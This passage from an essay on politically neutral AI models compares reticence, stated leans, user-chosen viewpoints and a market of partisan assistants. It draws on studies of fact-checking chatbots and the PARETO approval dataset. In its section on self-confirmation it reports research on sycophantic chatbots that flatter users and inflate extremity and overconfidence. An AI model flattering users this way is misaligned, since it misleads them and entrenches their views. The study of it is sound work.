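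The mismatched chatbots also left people trusting AI less. Compared with people whose own party's chatbot agreed with them, every other group trusted AI less, but the gap was almost twice as large for the mismatched chatbots as for an opposing-party chatbot that disagreed. Kim and colleagues had not planned this analysis in advance, and part of the gap could come from people trusting AI more after it agreed with them. A polite tone can also hide a mismatch. Among people whose own party's chatbot disagreed with them, 46% did not report that it had mostly disagreed.

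An assistant that called itself left-leaning would often give answers that didn't fit the label, because models' leans vary with the issue. A more useful disclosure would describe test results on the subject being discussed, for example that the assistant's answers on rent control had favoured tenants' groups in most tests. Outside researchers would need to run the tests, since a company has reasons to make its own product look good.

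### Letting the user set the viewpoint

Users can already choose a viewpoint to some extent, since OpenAI describes most of its Model Spec as guidelines that users and deployers can override. A developer could make this easier by adding a menu with options such as conservative, socialist, libertarian and none.

The main benefit of letting people choose an assistant's viewpoint is autonomy. Someone who has chosen a libertarian assistant knows where its arguments come from and can switch it off. The developer isn't pressing a view on anyone, so much of the professional rationale no longer applies, just as a lawyer who argues a client's case doesn't abuse the client's trust. People could also choose a viewpoint they reject in order to hear the strongest case for it.

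Given a choice of viewpoints, most people would probably pick the one closest to their own. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026), 293 Americans chose between two chatbots to check political headlines. One searched left-leaning outlets such as The Guardian and MSNBC, and the other searched right-leaning ones such as Fox News and Breitbart. Among liberals, 89% chose the left-leaning chatbot, while 64% of conservatives chose the right-leaning one.

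People also tend to like being agreed with. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) describes an experiment in which 500 people tried a flattering AI, a neutral one and a challenging one. When asked to choose one to keep talking to, 55% picked the flattering one. They tended to say that it understood them best, not that its advice was the most useful.

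#### How harmful is self-confirmation?

An assistant that always takes the user's side could make their views more extreme. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* reports this effect in three experiments that Steve Rathje and colleagues ran with 3,285 people. The topics included gun control, abortion and immigration, according to PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*.

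However, ordinary flattery may not be enough to cause this. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, flattering advice still made people's choices more alike on average, according to the abstract quoted by Human Progress. The study covered 1,500 people and 30 kinds of decision, and most of the experts the researchers surveyed had not expected this result. The AI favoured considerations that supported the user's first inclination, but it evidently still gave enough opposing ones to change some minds. An assistant set to a fixed political viewpoint might leave those out, so the result is only partly reassuring.

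Self-confirmation seems less of a danger on factual questions. In another experiment by He, Horne and Nevo, 412 people used both chatbots. When a chatbot correctly confirmed a true headline, trust in it rose by an average of 0.93 points on a five-point scale, and the chatbot's politics made little difference. People accepted corrections from the other side's chatbot more readily than DiGiuseppe and Robison's results might suggest. This may be because He, Horne and Nevo listed the chatbot's sources and didn't warn anyone that it was biased against them.

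Wrong verdicts also swayed participants, whose trust in a true headline fell by 0.96 points when a chatbot called it false. Such mistakes were fairly rare, partly because the researchers told both chatbots to consult fact-checking sites where possible. But across the two experiments, the left-leaning chatbot correctly labelled 88–91% of true headlines and the right-leaning one 80–86%. A viewpoint setting that also limits an assistant's sources could therefore give some users less accurate answers than others.

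#### The effect on public opinion

In the simple model of influence, a choice of viewpoints could push opinions slightly further apart without changing the average. The same five people start at 20, 40, 50, 60 and 80, on a scale where 0 is the left end. The two on the left follow an assistant at 20, the two on the right follow one at 80, and the person at 50 keeps a balanced assistant. If everyone gives their assistant a weight of 0.1, the people at 40 and 60 move to 38 and 62, and the others stay where they are. The mean remains 50, while the standard deviation rises from 20 to 20.4.

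Choice therefore avoids homogenisation across the whole population, though it makes people within each camp more alike. It can still shift the average view. If the person in the middle picks the assistant at 20, they move to 47 and the mean falls to 49.4. In the experiment by He and colleagues, 75% of moderates chose the left-leaning chatbot. They may simply have preferred its news outlets, but the political effect of offering a choice would still depend heavily on what undecided people picked.

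The developer would also keep a lot of power, because it would have to decide what a conservative or a socialist thinks about each issue. And the viewpoints would share one underlying model, so any mistake in that model could appear in all of them. Both of He and colleagues' chatbots, for instance, ran on GPT 5.1.

### A market of openly political assistants

Competition between companies would deal with some of these problems. No single developer would define every viewpoint, and an assistant built by socialists would probably make a better case for socialism than a socialist setting written by a company in San Francisco. Critics would also know whom to criticise. Under the professional rationale, an openly partisan assistant would be more like an editorial writer than a news reporter.

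Assistants from different companies treat political questions differently, but the companies don't generally advertise this, and an assistant's behaviour can change without notice. Timoneda compared two releases of Grok and found that the older one adapted its answers on abortion to both liberals and conservatives, while the newer one did so only for conservatives. A political label would stay accurate only if the assistant were retested with each release.

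People also choose assistants for reasons other than politics. Someone who picks the assistant that is best with spreadsheets would get its politics too, just as people who bought a newspaper for the racing results also got its editorial views. Because there are only a few leading companies, the most useful assistant could spread its owner's views far beyond the people who share them. A market would therefore protect against public opinion shifting in one direction only if people with different politics could find similarly good assistants that suited them.

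The most serious objection is that people might no longer have any source of information in common. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue that one AI source trusted by everyone is better than several that hostile groups each trust separately. They accept that there are good reasons to build assistants for advocacy, but want some widely used assistants to keep the trust of all sides. That requires people who disagree to approve of the same answer, so the researchers tested whether such people do.

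### What a balanced answer costs

Stray and colleagues define a politically neutral answer as one that achieves "maximum equal approval". Let s₁ and s₂ be the average approval an answer gets from the two sides of an issue, from 0 to 1. The definition works in two steps:

1. Discard any answer if another one does better with one side and at least as well with the other.
2. From the answers that remain, choose the one with the smallest gap between s₁ and s₂.

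Without the first step, an answer that everyone hated equally would count as neutral.

The PARETO dataset covers 20 issues on which Americans disagree about values, including abortion, gun control and immigration. It has 10 questions on each issue, taken from Reddit posts and ranging from neutral to strongly partisan. Five models answered every question in their normal way. GPT 5.4 also wrote an answer for each side and a balanced answer, which gave each side a short paragraph and closed with a sentence about trade-offs. Altogether, 7,434 Americans gave 208,152 ratings of the answers.

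The table shows average approval across all 20 issues.

| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT, arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT, arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 |

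People who disagreed about an issue often approved of the same answer. On every issue, at least one answer scored above 0.60 with both sides. The balanced answer came closest to maximum equal approval on 60% of issues, and no other type did so on more than 15%. Replacing an answer that took the reader's side with the balanced one lowered approval by less than 10% on average, for both liberals and conservatives.

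The loss was higher than average in some cases, including 26% for conservatives on abortion and 14% for liberals on moving money away from the police. Some participants objected to hearing the other side at all. One wrote, "There is no place for school vouchers, period."

Four of the five models gave default answers that liberals approved of more than conservatives did. Conservatives approved of the balanced answers almost exactly as much as liberals did, so a general distrust of AI doesn't explain the gap. Grok's default answers were about equally popular with both sides, but both preferred the balanced answers. The lean also varied by issue. Most models' answers on school vouchers and hate speech were more popular with conservatives, and Grok's lean switched sides from one issue to another. A single label such as "leans liberal" would therefore mislead users on some subjects.

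These figures also allow a rough comparison with a choice of viewpoints. If the public were evenly split, average approval would be about 0.61 for an assistant that took one side and just under 0.69 for a balanced one. It would be just under 0.75 if everyone got an answer from their own side. So balance is clearly more popular than one opinion for everybody, and not much less popular than letting people hear their own side.

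#### What approval can't measure

Stray and colleagues acknowledge that approval doesn't measure truth. They expect each side to object to the other's misleading arguments, which would push answers towards accuracy, but they haven't tested this. Such objections also wouldn't help with mistakes that both sides make. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's initial sample, 93% of people held at least one of the six economic misconceptions, so an answer that repeated a popular misconception might get very high approval.

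Approval doesn't measure influence either. The researchers didn't test whether the answers changed anyone's mind, and a well-liked answer with a subtle slant could be more persuasive than an annoying one. They also didn't test the most relevant alternative to reticence, a balanced answer followed by an opinion. Their one-sided answers were advocacy throughout, so a balanced answer with one added sentence of opinion might lose much less approval from the other side.

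### The four policies compared

A developer could combine these policies by giving balanced answers by default, letting users ask for a particular viewpoint, and publishing the political leanings that outside tests find. The table compares each policy on its own, first against the five reasons for professional reticence and then against the three worries about scale.

| Reason for reticence | Reticence by default | Stated lean | Viewpoint set by the user | Market of declared politics |
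|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power over a dependent person | Spares users unwanted opinions, but not a hidden slant | Warns users, but may put them off good advice | Little unwanted pressure, but more flattery | Depends on how easily users can leave |
| Captive audience | User can hear both sides in one place | User hears a view, but knows to question it | User can switch at any time | User can switch, unless a school or employer chose the assistant |
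| Limits of expertise | No verdict to mistake for expertise | User has a reason to doubt the verdict | One-sided case may still sound expert | One-sided case may still sound expert |
| Trust in an institution | High if the answers really are balanced | Lower among people on the other side | Fairly high, since the developer backs no side | High among supporters, low among opponents |
| Respect for the user's judgment | Gives arguments without a verdict | Helps if the description is accurate | Most control, with a risk of self-confirmation | Choice of politics is tied to price and quality |
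| Directional shift | Smaller, but a slant can remain | Smaller, but accurate corrections also lose force | Depends on what undecided users pick | Depends on which assistants are most popular |
| Homogenisation | Possible if everyone gets the same summary | Possible among users who accept the view | Unlikely overall, possible within each camp | Unlikely overall, possible within each camp |
| Developer's power over opinion | Remains, and is hard to see | Remains, but is easier to see if outsiders check | Remains, since the developer defines each viewpoint | Divided among a few companies |
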